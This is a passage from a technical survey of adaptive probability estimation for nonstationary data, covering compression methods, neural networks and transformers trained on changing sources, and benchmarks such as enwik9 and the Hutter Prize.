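Many designs start with large steps and then reduce them, because the first few symbols in a context provide most of the predictor's information about it. *Data Compression Explained* describes a rule that divides the prediction error by n + ½, where n is the number of symbols seen in the context. While n grows, the estimate is close to a plain average. n stops growing at a set limit, after which each update corrects a fixed fraction of the error. This rule avoids the loss from a slow start, but choosing the limit still involves the same trade-off. The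 book recommends large limits for uniform data such as pure text and small ones for mixed data, such as text with embedded images.

The steps can also keep shrinking indefinitely. In one of Mattern's 2015 versions, N grows in proportion to the square root of the number of symbols seen, from about 35 at the thousandth symbol to about 1,100 at the millionth. This method doesn't require knowing the length of the string in advance, and it raises the bound by a factor of only about 1.41, compared with 3.41 for restarting with a new fixed rate each time the length doubles. However, the method takes hundreds of symbols to adjust to a change near the end of a long string.

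O'Neill and colleagues apply decay to Context Tree Weighting, a method by Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens. Context Tree Weighting averages over many ways of choosing how many preceding bits each prediction depends on, with a KT estimator for each context. At each context, it gives half the weight to that context's estimator and half to the product of the probabilities from two longer contexts. Partition Tree Weighting later used a similar recursion over blocks of time. Adaptive Context Tree Weighting keeps the structure of the original method but multiplies the counts by 1 − γ after each update, which requires almost no extra time or memory.

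The main design choice is how to set γ. A fixed γ gives every context the same window, which the user must choose. If γ instead shrinks with the total length of the data, it drops sharply for a context that returns after a long absence. O'Neill and colleagues therefore also tried making γ depend on the number of visits k to the context, for example γ = 0.1 k^(−0.33). The effective window, 1/γ, is then about 10 symbols on the first visit, 98 on the thousandth and 950 on the millionth.

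With this formula, rare contexts adapt quickly while common ones become stable. But short contexts collect visits fastest and, in this method, influence predictions most, so the whole predictor may adapt slowly. In another version, all the contexts that apply to a given bit use the γ of the longest one, which has the fewest visits. The gains over the original method came mainly on sets of different files joined together.

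### Two rates at once

A coder can also keep a fast and a slow estimate and average them. Versatile Video Coding, a video standard completed in 2020, does this for every context. Its coder turns each decision, such as whether a coefficient is zero, into binary symbols and compresses them with arithmetic coding. Schwarz, Coban and colleagues (2021), in *Quantization and Entropy Coding in the Versatile Video Coding (VVC) Standard*, explain that earlier standards kept one estimate per context and updated them all at the same rate, while the new standard sets a separate pair of rates for each context. The designers chose these rates by training, and all of them are powers of 1/2, so the updates need no multiplication. The two estimates take 24 bits of memory per context, up from 7 in the preceding standard, and in a software test the new coder processed about 7% fewer symbols per second.

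The designers' argument for two rates starts from the variance formula above. If successive symbols were independent, an estimate that started at the right value should never move, so the best rate would be zero. In practice, larger rates worked better. Schwarz and colleagues measured the correlation between neighbouring symbols in compressed video, in chunks of 4,096 symbols, and found values from about −0.05 to 0.45, mostly positive. They cite an analysis of a source whose correlations fade steadily with distance, for which the best pair is one estimate that stays at the long-run probability and another that moves at a rate depending on the correlation. Since the long-run probability isn't known exactly in a real coder, the slow estimate also has to move a little, so that a wrong starting value gradually loses its influence.

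The source in that analysis is stationary, like the swapped coins in the first section, so the success of a fast estimate does not prove that the data are nonstationary.

Averaging a fast and a slow estimate with fixed weights has no clear advantage when the source changes abruptly. With N = 16 and N = 128, the average loses about 0.009 bits per flip on a stationary coin, roughly the same as a single estimate with N = 40. After the coin's probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, the average adapts faster for the first 30 flips or so, but then lags because half of the prediction still comes from the slow estimate. In total, the jump adds about 60 bits with the average and 45 with the single estimate. Fixed Share could shift weight towards whichever estimate is predicting better, but would need more computation per symbol.

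### Counters that discard contrary evidence

All the rules so far discount old symbols at a rate that doesn't depend on what the new symbols are. PAQ, a family of open-source compressors that Mahoney began in 2002, uses counters that discard more of the old counts when a new symbol contradicts them. *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression* (Mahoney, 2005) introduces these counters with the example of a context in which ten zeros were followed by five ones. If the source is stationary, the probability that the next symbol is a one should be about 1/3. But it may be simpler to suppose that the source changed after the tenth symbol, in which case only the five ones are relevant.

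Mahoney's compromise is the semi-stationary rule. When a bit occurs, the counter adds 1 to that bit's count. If the count n of the opposite bit is above 2, it falls to n/2 + 1, rounded down. The example then develops as follows:

| Ones seen after the ten zeros | Count of zeros | Count of ones | Estimated probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1/7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |
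| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 5/7 |

At the end, the KT estimator would give a 1 a probability of only 0.34. The difference is greater after a longer history. Under Mahoney's rule, eight ones in a row are enough to outweigh a thousand zeros. The total count also falls, from 10 to 7 after the first 1. PAQ sums weighted counts from many contexts, so a counter that has just been wrong also has less influence on the combined prediction. A small constant added to both sums prevents probabilities of zero.

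On a coin with a fixed bias, the same rule keeps discarding useful data. Suppose a 1 occurs after every nine zeros. The counts settle into a cycle, with 20 zeros and 2 ones just before each 1 and 11 zeros and 3 ones just after it. The estimated probability of a 1 keeps swinging between 0.09 and 0.21, although the true proportion is 0.1.

Later PAQ versions learn from the data how to interpret such histories. *Data Compression Explained* calls this an indirect model. One table stores a short summary of each context's history, giving roughly how many zeros and ones occurred and which came last. A second table records what has usually followed each summary. In ZPAQ, a later member of the family, ten zeros followed by a 1 give a summary of seven zeros and one 1. The estimated probability that the next bit is 1 starts at 1/6 for this summary, and the coder adjusts it each time a context with that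 summary occurs. The estimate rises if a surprising 1 usually signals a change in this file, and falls if it is usually an isolated exception. Contexts with similar histories thus share an estimate of how likely a change is, which could not be learned from the few symbols seen in a single context.

### New tables for each block

DEFLATE, the format behind zip and gzip, handles changing symbol frequencies by dividing the data into blocks rather than gradually forgetting old counts. For each block, the encoder can count the symbols, build a suitable code and send a description of that code before the data. The decoder uses that code until the block ends. The other coders in this section update their estimates after every symbol, and their decoders repeat the updates, so they never have to send a description of the code.

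A block coder has no delay after a change if a block begins where the change occurs, because the encoder has already seen the data that follow. For the 2,000 flips of two coins, it could send the change point and both biases in about 22 bits, roughly what the restarted KT estimator needed, while an estimate with N = 32 would lose about 70 bits. Merhav's lower bound still applies to the block coder, which has to describe the new statistics.

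The result depends heavily on where the blocks begin. If the second block starts 100 flips too late, using the old table for those flips wastes about 254 bits. Short blocks reduce this risk, but each one needs its own table, even when nothing has changed. With steady drift there is no right place to start a new block, and every table is somewhat out of date for part of its block.

DEFLATE also replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies. These references can cross block boundaries but can reach back at most 32,768 bytes. The format therefore restarts its symbol frequencies abruptly but uses a sliding window for repeated strings.

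## Experiments on artificial sources with a known optimum

The bounds for Partition Tree Weighting, Fixed Share and decaying counts hold for every string, so they may be far above what these methods lose on typical data. Researchers can measure typical losses by generating sequences from a source they designed. They know the probability of every symbol, so they can compute a predictor's redundancy directly. With a real file, they can only compare one compressor with another, because nobody knows how small the file could get.

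If researchers also choose the rule that generates the change points and biases, they can sometimes compute the shortest achievable average code length. The Bayesian mixture achieves this length by weighting every combination of change points and biases by its probability under the rule. The mixture still has some redundancy compared with the true source, and researchers can measure this separately from the avoidable redundancy that other methods add.

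### Partition Tree Weighting and its rivals

Veness and colleagues tested Partition Tree Weighting on binary strings of 8,192 symbols with 0 to 20 change points, and on strings of 65,536 symbols with 0 to 40. They averaged the redundancy over 50 runs, drawing new biases and change points uniformly at random for each run. The base model was the KT estimator. They compared Partition Tree Weighting with a KT estimator with decaying counts, Willems and Krom's Live-and-Die Coding, and György and colleagues' method at a setting that made it about five times as slow as Partition Tree Weighting.

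Partition Tree Weighting clearly had the lowest redundancy when there were few segments. With many segments, it and the method of György and colleagues both had lower redundancy than the other two methods, and the slower of these two was slightly better when there were the most change points.

The theory in the earlier sections predicts much of this. If the source doesn't change, Partition Tree Weighting needs at most one bit more than the KT estimator, so its redundancy is at most 8.5 bits on the shorter strings and 10 on the longer ones. Decaying counts with N = 100 have a redundancy of about 30 bits on an unchanging coin over 8,192 symbols and 240 over 65,536. With 20 changes in the shorter string, Merhav's leading terms alone come to about 400 bits, so a steady loss of 30 bits matters much less.

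The results also depend on how the biases were drawn. Two biases drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by less than 0.1 about a fifth of the time, and a predictor loses little by ignoring such a change. The gaps between the methods might be different in tests with only large changes.

### How training leads to an adaptive predictor

Partition Tree Weighting adapts because its designers built in a prior over change points. A neural network can learn similar behaviour through training. At each training step, a program draws random change points and biases and generates a sequence from them. The network predicts each symbol from the earlier ones, without access to the change points or biases, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the log loss.

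A simple case without changes shows why this leads to Bayesian predictions. Suppose half the training sequences come from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.1, and half from a coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9. Of the sequences that begin with a 1, 82% continue with another 1. Log loss is lowest when predictions equal the true frequencies, so the best prediction after an initial 1 is 0.82. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because after one 1 the second coin is in use with probability 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The network can therefore make Bayesian predictions by matching the frequencies in its training data, without a rule for inferring which coin is in use.

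Genewein and colleagues give the general argument. If the program generates source τ with probability ψ(τ), the training sequences as a whole follow the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ over sources τ of ψ(τ) τ(x)

On data drawn from the mixture ξ, a predictor ρ uses D(ξ‖ρ) more bits on average than ξ does. This divergence is zero only if ρ equals ξ, so training pushes the network towards the mixture. When the sources have change points, the mixture includes every possible position of those points, and the best predictor behaves as if it were weighing these positions against each other.

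A model needs memory to match the mixture because the mixture's predictions depend on earlier symbols. In the two-coin case, a model without memory has to make the same prediction after a 0 as after a 1, so its best choice is always 1/2, which takes one bit per flip. The mixture soon identifies the coin and then needs only 0.47 bits per flip. A model that uses only the last k symbols also predicts worse than the mixture in principle, but Genewein and colleagues expect the gap to shrink as k grows.

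The argument does not guarantee that any actual network will reach the optimum. Some setting of the network's parameters has to produce the right predictions, and training has to find that setting. Experiments are needed to test whether both conditions hold.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained LSTMs, recurrent networks with a memory that they update at every step, on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. The sources were stationary, so each 20-step sequence kept the same parameters throughout. After training, the networks' outputs were almost indistinguishable from those of the Bayes-optimal solutions. They also trained a small network to translate the LSTM's internal state into the counts that the optimal predictor keeps, and another to translate the counts into the internal state. Both translations worked well,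 so the LSTM's memory held roughly the same information as the counts.

### Networks trained on changing coins

In 2023, Genewein and colleagues extended these tests to piecewise stationary coins. They compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, versions of both with an added stack for storing information, and a transformer. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can look back at every earlier symbol in its input. In preliminary tests the larger networks of each type did better, so the main experiments used recurrent networks with 256 units and transformers with 16 layers. Genewein and colleagues trained each type ten times from different random starting points and tested it on 10,000 new sequences of 256 symbols.

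The experiments used four rules for placing the change points. The first gives every segment the same length. The second draws each segment's length uniformly from 1 to 256. The third uses the prior of Partition Tree Weighting, which for a sequence of this length produces four changes on average, but none half the time. The fourth uses the prior of Willems's predictor, under which the probability of a change is 1/2 after the first symbol of a segment, 1/20 after the tenth and 1/200 after the hundredth.

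| Rule for change points | Reference | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal segments | KT estimator restarted at the true change points (optimal) | Reached the reference |
| Uniform segment lengths | Willems's predictor (not optimal) | Beat the reference |
| Partition Tree Weighting prior | Partition Tree Weighting (optimal) | Nearly reached it in the best runs; the plain recurrent network was slightly worse |
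| Willems's prior | Willems's predictor (optimal) | Almost exactly equal in every run |

When all segments had the same length, the networks learned that length and predicted each change before it happened. Genewein and colleagues had no exact Bayesian method to compare with when segment lengths were drawn from a uniform distribution, so this result also shows that training has a practical use. A network can learn to predict a pattern of change from generated examples, even when nobody has derived an efficient algorithm for it.

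The type of memory may matter more on other tasks. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used hidden Markov processes with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence had its own probabilities for moving between states and producing symbols, and began with a header that encoded these probabilities. On 2,000 new sequences, the transformer's predictions diverged from the exact answer by only about 0.00016 bits on average. Mamba, a newer kind of network with a fixed-size memory, also did well, but an LSTM and a network without memory failed.

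Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can gather evidence about a fixed quantity but cannot follow a hidden state that changes. Genewein and colleagues found that LSTMs followed a coin's changing bias almost optimally, so that conclusion doesn't hold in general. The results may differ because all the coin sequences in a training run followed the same rule for change, whereas the hidden Markov task required the network to read a new rule from each sequence's header and apply it.

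### Tests on other patterns of change

A network that has learned one rule for change points can do worse under another. Genewein and colleagues took networks trained on the two priors and tested them on segments of uniform length. The networks trained on Willems's prior had almost the same redundancy as Willems's predictor. Those trained on the Partition Tree Weighting prior did slightly better than Partition Tree Weighting, but this advantage was smaller for the types of network that had matched the method more closely in the first test. The networks had therefore learned the method's assumptions as well as its ability to adapt.

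Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols generated with the Partition Tree Weighting prior and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. All the networks fell further behind the exact method as the length grew, although their predictions remained reasonable. The LSTMs, with or without a stack, did best. In a sample sequence of 512 symbols, the transformer had trouble after symbol 256, the length of its training sequences.

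Part of this loss comes from where the changes occur. Under the Partition Tree Weighting prior, the most likely change point is the middle of the sequence, which is symbol 128 in training and symbol 256 in a test of length 512. On one unchanging sequence of 512 symbols, most of the LSTM's extra bits came around symbol 128 and symbol 384, which would have been the middle of a second training sequence. Across 500 test sequences, the networks underestimated the probability of a change at symbol 256. They did worse than the exact method when the coin changed there, but all except the transformer did better than it when the coin never changed.

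Networks trained on sequences of 32 symbols did worse than networks trained on sequences of the test length, even when the test sequences were shorter than 32 symbols. A sequence that short can't overload a network's memory, so the worse results in this case must come from the different positions of the changes.

For longer sequences, *Universal priors* (2026) suggests another cause for transformers on stationary data whose order does not matter. A transformer's attention computes weighted averages over its input, and an average does not indicate how many items went into it. The paper shows that a transformer trained on n observations and tested on a larger number m behaves approximately like a Bayesian predictor that gives each observation a weight of n/m. A transformer trained on 256 observations would therefore be about as uncertain after 4,096 observations as after 256. On a stationary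 source, this wastes information but does little harm.

The variety of sources in the training data also affects what a transformer learns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies transformers trained on sequences from a set of Markov chains. It finds that four Bayesian predictors describe their behaviour well, and that which one fits best depends on the number of chains and the length of training. Two of the four treat the chains in the training set as the only ones possible. A network that behaves like either of these has the same limitation on a new chain as Fixed Share has when none of its experts fits.

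### One change point in a regression task

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, asked how large a transformer has to be to handle an unknown change point. The input is a series of pairs (x, y), where y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus noise. The weights change once, and the transformer has to predict the next y. The task uses squared error instead of log loss, but the optimal predictor is again a Bayesian average:

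prediction = Σ over candidate change points k of αₖ mₖ

Here mₖ is the best prediction if the weights changed after pair k, and αₖ is the probability of that change point given the data so far.

Dudley and colleagues prove that a transformer with four layers can approximate this average as closely as desired:

1. The first layer computes running totals of the products that regression needs, at every position.
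2. The second layer looks up the total at each candidate change point and subtracts it from the latest total, which leaves the total for the pairs since that point.
3. The last two layers compute each candidate's prediction and probability, then take the weighted average.

An attention head is a unit that retrieves information from one place in the input. The second layer needs one head for each candidate change point and one more for the latest total. If the change must fall between pairs 10 and 20, there are 11 candidates and the layer needs 12 heads. One head is enough if the change point is known, but if it could be anywhere, the number of heads grows with the length of the input. Willems's predictor has the same difficulty because its list of starting points also grows.

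The proof contains a gap. Its formula for αₖ uses only the data after each candidate point, on the grounds that the terms for earlier data cancel. In general they don't, because each candidate assigns a different set of pairs to the old weights. The construction should still work once the formula is corrected, since the running totals also contain what is needed for the earlier data.

The theorem says only that suitable parameters exist, so Dudley and colleagues also trained transformers on inputs of 30 pairs, with the change point drawn uniformly from 10 to 20. They compared four levels of information:

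- no information about the change point;
- the range in which it falls;
- the exact point, known from the start;
- the exact point, revealed only after the change.

In 5,000 test sequences, all with the change after pair 12, the transformer given the change point from the start did about as well as a regression that uses only data from the current segment. It also had the lowest error before the change, because the other models' predictions allowed for a change that had not yet happened. Immediately after the change, the other three models used outdated weights and made larger errors. The transformer that was given the change point at that time caught up after one step, while the remaining two needed several more pairs.

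The transformer given no information did about as well as the one told the range. The first had seen only changes between 10 and 20 in training, so it had in effect learned the range. The transformer told the range closely followed the Bayesian average over all the candidates. Results were similar on a harder task, in which the input was a series of 40 states of a linear system whose rules changed once.

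In another version, the new weights were roughly the old ones with their signs reversed. Discarding the old data would then be a mistake, since they reveal the new weights almost exactly. The transformer that was given the change point learned to use the old data and matched a regression designed for this relationship. A KT estimator with restarts or decaying counts could not use such a pattern. But the advantage depends on the next change following the same pattern. Apart from trials on real disease and financial data, all the test changes followed the training rule, so the experiments don't show what happens after two changes or a change at pair 25.

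### Gradual drift

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied a similar regression task in which the weights drift instead of jumping. Before each example, the weight vector w changes according to

wᵢ = γ wᵢ₋₁ + random noise

With γ = 0.95, the correlation between the weights at two times halves with every 13 or 14 examples between them. For any γ below 1, this source approaches a stationary one, much like the swapped coins in the first section.

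The model is a simplified form of gated linear attention, a relative of the transformer's attention mechanism that needs less computation. It summarises all past examples in a single matrix S and multiplies this matrix by a forgetting factor λ before adding each new example. Older examples therefore lose weight as they do with exponentially decaying counts, unless λ = 1, which gives all examples equal weight. Qin and colleagues prove that training the other parameters leads to the lowest possible error for the chosen λ.

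They also derive how the error depends on λ. For long inputs and many weights, the reduction in error compared with always predicting zero is roughly proportional to

(1 − λ²) / (1 − λγ)²

The reduction is greatest when λ equals γ, so the model should forget at the same rate as the weights lose their correlation. With γ = 0.95, λ = 0.80 gives about 61% of the maximum reduction, and λ = 0.99 gives about 55%. With λ = 1, the reduction shrinks to zero as the input gets longer. Outside this simplified case, the best λ also depends on the noise and the inputs.

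The other parameters keep the values that suited the drift in training, so the formula for the test error includes the statistics of both the training and the test data. In experiments with ten weights and up to 100 examples, the choice of the forgetting factor λ strongly affected the error at every speed of drift. Models with more layers had lower errors. Qin and colleagues suggest that the layers work at different timescales, like the fast and slow estimates in a video coder, but they do not analyse this formally. They set λ by hand, so the experiments show that a suitable λ helps but do not show that training would find one.

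Qin and colleagues report that their one-layer model had a lower error than two standard adaptive filters, least mean squares and recursive least squares. The table gives the filters' errors and, in the last column, the long-run error of always predicting zero, calculated for inputs with a variance of 1.

| γ | Least mean squares | Recursive least squares | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.264 | 0.256 | 0.278 |
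| 0.85 | 0.317 | 0.375 | 0.360 |
| 0.925 | 0.606 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| 0.95 | 1.007 | 0.888 | 1.026 |
| 0.975 | 1.476 | 1.292 | 2.025 |

In all but the last row, the filters did little better than predicting zero, and in one case a filter did worse. Both filters used the same settings at every speed of drift. Recursive least squares with a forgetting factor of 0.98 averages over about 50 examples, but with γ = 0.8 the weights lose half their correlation in about three examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the trained model would beat a well-tuned filter.

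### Changing decision problems

Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, considered problems in which a program chooses actions and the rewards change. They measured dynamic regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the action that is best at the time. Over T rounds, they prove that a suitably trained transformer can keep this regret, apart from logarithmic factors, to the order of

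min(√(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T)

J is the number of segments and Δ is the total amount by which the rewards change. With J = 5 segments and T = 1,000 rounds, √(JT) is about 71. The order of growth is the best possible.

The proof builds two familiar mechanisms into a transformer. One limits the data to windows of various lengths, and the other restarts the learning algorithm when a test detects a change. The guarantee requires on the order of T³ log T training sequences, which is more than 40 million for T = 200 rounds, ignoring constant factors.

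Chen and colleagues trained a transformer on bandit problems with ten options, whose rewards rose and fell in a regular wave. They used 100,000 training samples for each of four wave periods, ranging from 50 to 200 rounds. They then tested it on periods of about 56 rounds, which is within the training range, and about 40, which is slightly below it. The transformer did about as well as two standard algorithms and versions of them designed for changing rewards, and sometimes better. The test rewards followed the same kind of wave as in training, so the transformer had to handle a new speed but not a new pattern.

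### From coins to natural data

Experimenters decide how easy the changes are to detect. After a coin's bias jumps from 0.1 to 0.9, each flip provides an average of 2.5 bits of evidence for the new bias over the old one. After a jump from 0.4 to 0.6, each flip provides only 0.12 bits on average, so any method needs about 20 times as many flips to reach the same confidence. Changes in natural data can be much easier to detect. For example, a few words are enough to show that a text has switched from English to French. Genewein and colleagues note that changes are unusually hard to detect with coins because each flip reveals so little.

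A new coin is much easier to learn than a text on a new subject, because the coin has only one unknown bias, while the text may bring new names, facts and phrases. Genewein and colleagues expect their results to extend to more complex segments but call this speculative. The optimum can't be computed for real data, so an experiment on text can't separate the bits lost because the source changed from those lost because the model predicts that kind of text poorly anyway.

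These experiments also differ from language modeling in their training data. In most of them, a program could generate any number of training sequences from the same rule it used for testing. A language model's training text contains many changes of topic, style and language, but no examples of changes that began after its training cutoff.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested whether language models trained on ordinary text adapt when a coin's bias changes. They used small open models, such as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and described a series of flips in words. The probability of heads was 0.75 for the first 50 flips and 0.25 for the next 50. After each flip, they recorded the probability the model gave to heads.

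A Bayesian update that weighted all flips equally did not explain these probabilities well, and would put heads at about 0.5 by the end. A version with slowly decaying counts, like those in practical compressors, fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. With a decay factor of 0.95, for example, its final estimate would be about 0.29. The models discounted old flips although nobody had trained them specifically on changing coins.

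The models' predictions were still some way from optimal. Before any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails, and in tests with a fixed bias, the predictions did not fully match that bias even after 100 flips. The good fit also doesn't explain why the models discounted older flips. Giving more weight to recent words may have improved their predictions on the training text, or the discounting may be a side effect of how the networks process long inputs.

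## Measurements of compressors on real files

Tests on real files can't measure redundancy directly, but they show when learning from the file during compression works better and when a frozen pretrained model does. The usual unit is bits per byte, the compressed size in bits divided by the original size in bytes. Uncompressed data take 8 bits per byte.

### Adaptive counts on single and joined files

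The Calgary Corpus is a collection of 18 files from the 1980s, including books, papers, compiled programs, a fax image and geophysical measurements. Veness and colleagues used it to test Partition Tree Weighting inside Context Tree Switching, a compressor that keeps a separate KT estimator for each context of up to 48 bits. They replaced these estimators with other methods and left the rest of the compressor unchanged. The table gives some of the results in bits per byte.

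| File | KT estimator | Decaying counts | Partition Tree Weighting | Live-and-Die Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| geo (measurements) | 4.38 | 4.30 | 4.20 | 4.37 |
| obj2 (compiled program) | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| book1 (novel) | 2.17 | 2.18 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| book2 (non-fiction) | 1.89 | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.46 |
| paper1 (article) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3.33 |

Partition Tree Weighting saved about 4% on the measurements and 6% on the compiled program, but almost nothing on the books. A compiled program contains instructions, tables and text, so its statistics probably change more than a novel's. The average saving over all 18 files was only 1.4%, and decaying counts achieved more than half of that with much less work.

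Live-and-Die Coding did far worse than the plain KT estimator on most files. With such long contexts, most estimators receive only a few bits, so a method that gives too much weight to change wastes bits in thousands of contexts. Partition Tree Weighting limits this waste by giving half its weight to the possibility that nothing changes.

O'Neill and colleagues tested Context Tree Weighting with and without decaying counts, first on the separate Calgary files and then on all 18 joined into one. On the separate files, their preferred version with decaying counts beat the original only on the measurements, two compiled programs and the fax image. On the joined file, it used 2.61 bits per byte and the original used 2.71.

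The files' standard sizes make it possible to calculate how much of this difference comes from joining them. Compressed separately, the files take about 1,026 kilobytes with the original method and 1,034 with the adaptive one. Joining them adds about 76 kilobytes with the original method but only 26 with the adaptive one. Decaying the counts therefore makes compression slightly worse on files with steady statistics but avoids about two thirds of the loss at the boundaries between files. On another set of test files, the original method compressed every individual file better, but the adaptive version compressed the joined set better.

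The content of a single file can also change a great deal from start to end. The adaptive version compressed an alphabetical word list to 23% of its size, compared with 35% for the original version. In such a list, the immediately preceding words are much more useful for predicting the next word than words that start with earlier letters.

The choice of model matters more than the treatment of old counts. PAQ8L, a member of Mahoney's PAQ family, compressed the joined Calgary files to only 1.52 bits per byte. O'Neill and colleagues point out that comparing it with their own programs isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned theirs less.

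### Networks that learn during compression

Some compressors train neural networks on the file while they compress it. cmix, by Byron Knoll, combines the predictions of more than 2,000 context models with those of an LSTM and keeps adjusting the models as it goes. NNCP, by Fabrice Bellard, starts with an untrained transformer and trains it on each part of the file after encoding that part. The decoder repeats this training on the text it has recovered, so the compressed file doesn't need to contain the network's weights.

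Such a compressor predicts badly at first and needs a long file to make up for the extra bits it uses while learning. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) compares results on two standard texts, the 152-kilobyte *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and enwik8, which is the first 100 megabytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The table also includes ts_zip, which uses a frozen language model with 169 million parameters, and Tacconelli's compressor, Nacrith, which combines a frozen model with simple predictors that learn from the file.

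| Compressor | Source of its knowledge | *Alice* (bits per byte) | enwik8 (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | Recent part of the file | 2.85 | 2.92 |
| PAQ8px | The file so far | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| cmix | The file so far | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| NNCP | The file so far | 3.96 | 1.19 |
| ts_zip | Earlier training | 1.14 | 1.11 |
| Nacrith | Earlier training and the file so far | 0.92 | 0.94 |

ts_zip needs 30% fewer bits than cmix on the short book, but only 5% fewer on enwik8. ts_zip's frozen model has learned English before it starts, whereas cmix has to learn it from the file.

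The figure of 3.96 for NNCP is less reliable than the others. Tacconelli cites another paper for it, does not describe the settings, and gives two different explanations for it: the time needed for training and the size of the network's weights. Slow learning is the more likely cause, since the decoder can reconstruct the weights. Other settings, such as a smaller network, might give a much better result on a short file.

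These compressors keep improving with more data. The *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, a ranking that Mahoney maintains, also gives results for enwik9, the first gigabyte of the same copy of Wikipedia. NNCP averages 0.85 bits per byte on it and cmix 0.86. If NNCP uses as many bits on the first 100 megabytes as it does on enwik8 alone, it averages about 0.82 on the rest. Part of this improvement may come from the text, since later articles may be easier to predict. Still, both programs' averages on enwik9 are below Nacrith's 0.94 on enwik8, although neither program was trained on English text beforehand.

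If the data change partway through a file, such a network has to replace whatever it learned that no longer applies. A switch from English to French would probably bring back some of the start-up loss, although the network could reuse what the two languages have in common. Learning also takes a lot of running time. In the benchmark's tests, NNCP took almost three days to compress enwik9 and about as long to restore it, while cmix took more than seven days each way.

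### Why records count the decompressor

The *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9 plus the size of the zipped decompressor. If the decompressor's size didn't count, anyone could win by putting a copy of enwik9 inside it and submitting an empty compressed file. In May 2026, NNCP ranked first with a total of 107,261,318 bytes, about 0.6% of which was the decompressor.

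A pretrained model's weights contain information about its training data, so a compressed size that excludes the weights can leave out much of the data the decoder needs. For example, Tacconelli cites a result of 0.66 bits per byte on enwik9 for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. That is a compressed file of 83 megabytes, smaller than NNCP's, but the decoder also needs about 140 gigabytes of weights, 140 times the size of the original text.

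The size of the weights matters less if a program compresses many files, because the user needs only one copy of them. Nacrith has about 500 megabytes of weights and saves about two bits per byte on enwik8 compared with gzip. At that rate, it saves more than the size of its weights after about two gigabytes of text. Nacrith's advantage over cmix on enwik8 is much smaller, and cmix would reduce it further on a longer text.

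The Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter sponsors, rewards smaller compressed versions of enwik9 and counts the program's size in the total. In April 2026, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* listed a record of 110,793,128 bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte, which Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set in September 2024 with fx2-cmix. Their total is larger than NNCP's, but the prize limits programs to about 50 hours of running time and 10 gigabytes of memory.

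Pretrained weights count toward an entry's total size in the competition, which strongly discourages their use. One 2026 entry, *cmix-obias*, includes a small pretrained network with 23,002 bytes of weights, enough for about 11,500 parameters at 16 bits each. The network has to save more than 23,002 bytes on enwik9 to be worth including.

Counting the program's size doesn't prevent authors from tuning the program to the file. The Hutter Prize rules allow an entry to fail on any input other than enwik9. *fx2-cmix* lists a new order for the Wikipedia articles among its changes. Placing similar articles next to each other makes the data change less abruptly, which helps an adaptive compressor, but an order chosen for enwik9 is useless for another text. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, suspects that recent entries are heavily overfitted to enwik9, though PAQ8 does not seem to be. The records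 are therefore good evidence of how small enwik9 can get, but weak evidence of how the same programs would handle other data.

### Text models on images and audio

A frozen language model can compress data that look nothing like its training text. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla, which had learned mainly from text, short pieces of images and speech recordings. It compressed the images to 43.4% of their size and the speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, reached 30.3%. These figures exclude the size of the model.

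Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, obtained the opposite result with open models. They mainly studied text from different years, which the models compressed to 3–11% of its original size. They also tested 13 of the models on grey-scale patches of news photographs and on radio recordings. Every model enlarged both, the images to 158–202% of their original size and the audio to 146–212%.

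Each byte can take 256 values, so a code that treats them all as equally likely needs 8 bits per byte, or 100% of the original size. Even the best result, 146%, is an average of 11.7 bits per byte. The models did worse than uniform guessing because they often assigned high probabilities to the wrong values. Taking an equal-weight average of the model's probability for the whole file and the uniform code's probability would have limited the expansion to one bit in total.

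The two studies presented the bytes to the models differently. Delétang and colleagues converted them to ASCII characters, which text models see constantly in training, and added any bits that didn't fit to the compressed size. Li and colleagues used special tokens that the models' vocabularies reserve for single bytes. Models normally need these tokens only to spell out rare characters that have no token of their own, so the models had probably rarely or never seen most of the byte tokens in training.

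Other differences between the studies explain less of the expansion. Model size is an unlikely cause, since Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters expanded the images to 194% of their original size and the 13-billion version to 159%. The images seem to have been about as hard to compress in both studies, because PNG reduced Li and colleagues' images to 65% and the other study's to 58.5%. The audio was much harder, as FLAC reduced it only to 76%. The unfamiliar tokens are the most plausible reason for the expansion, at least for images, but Li and colleagues did not repeat their test with ordinary characters.

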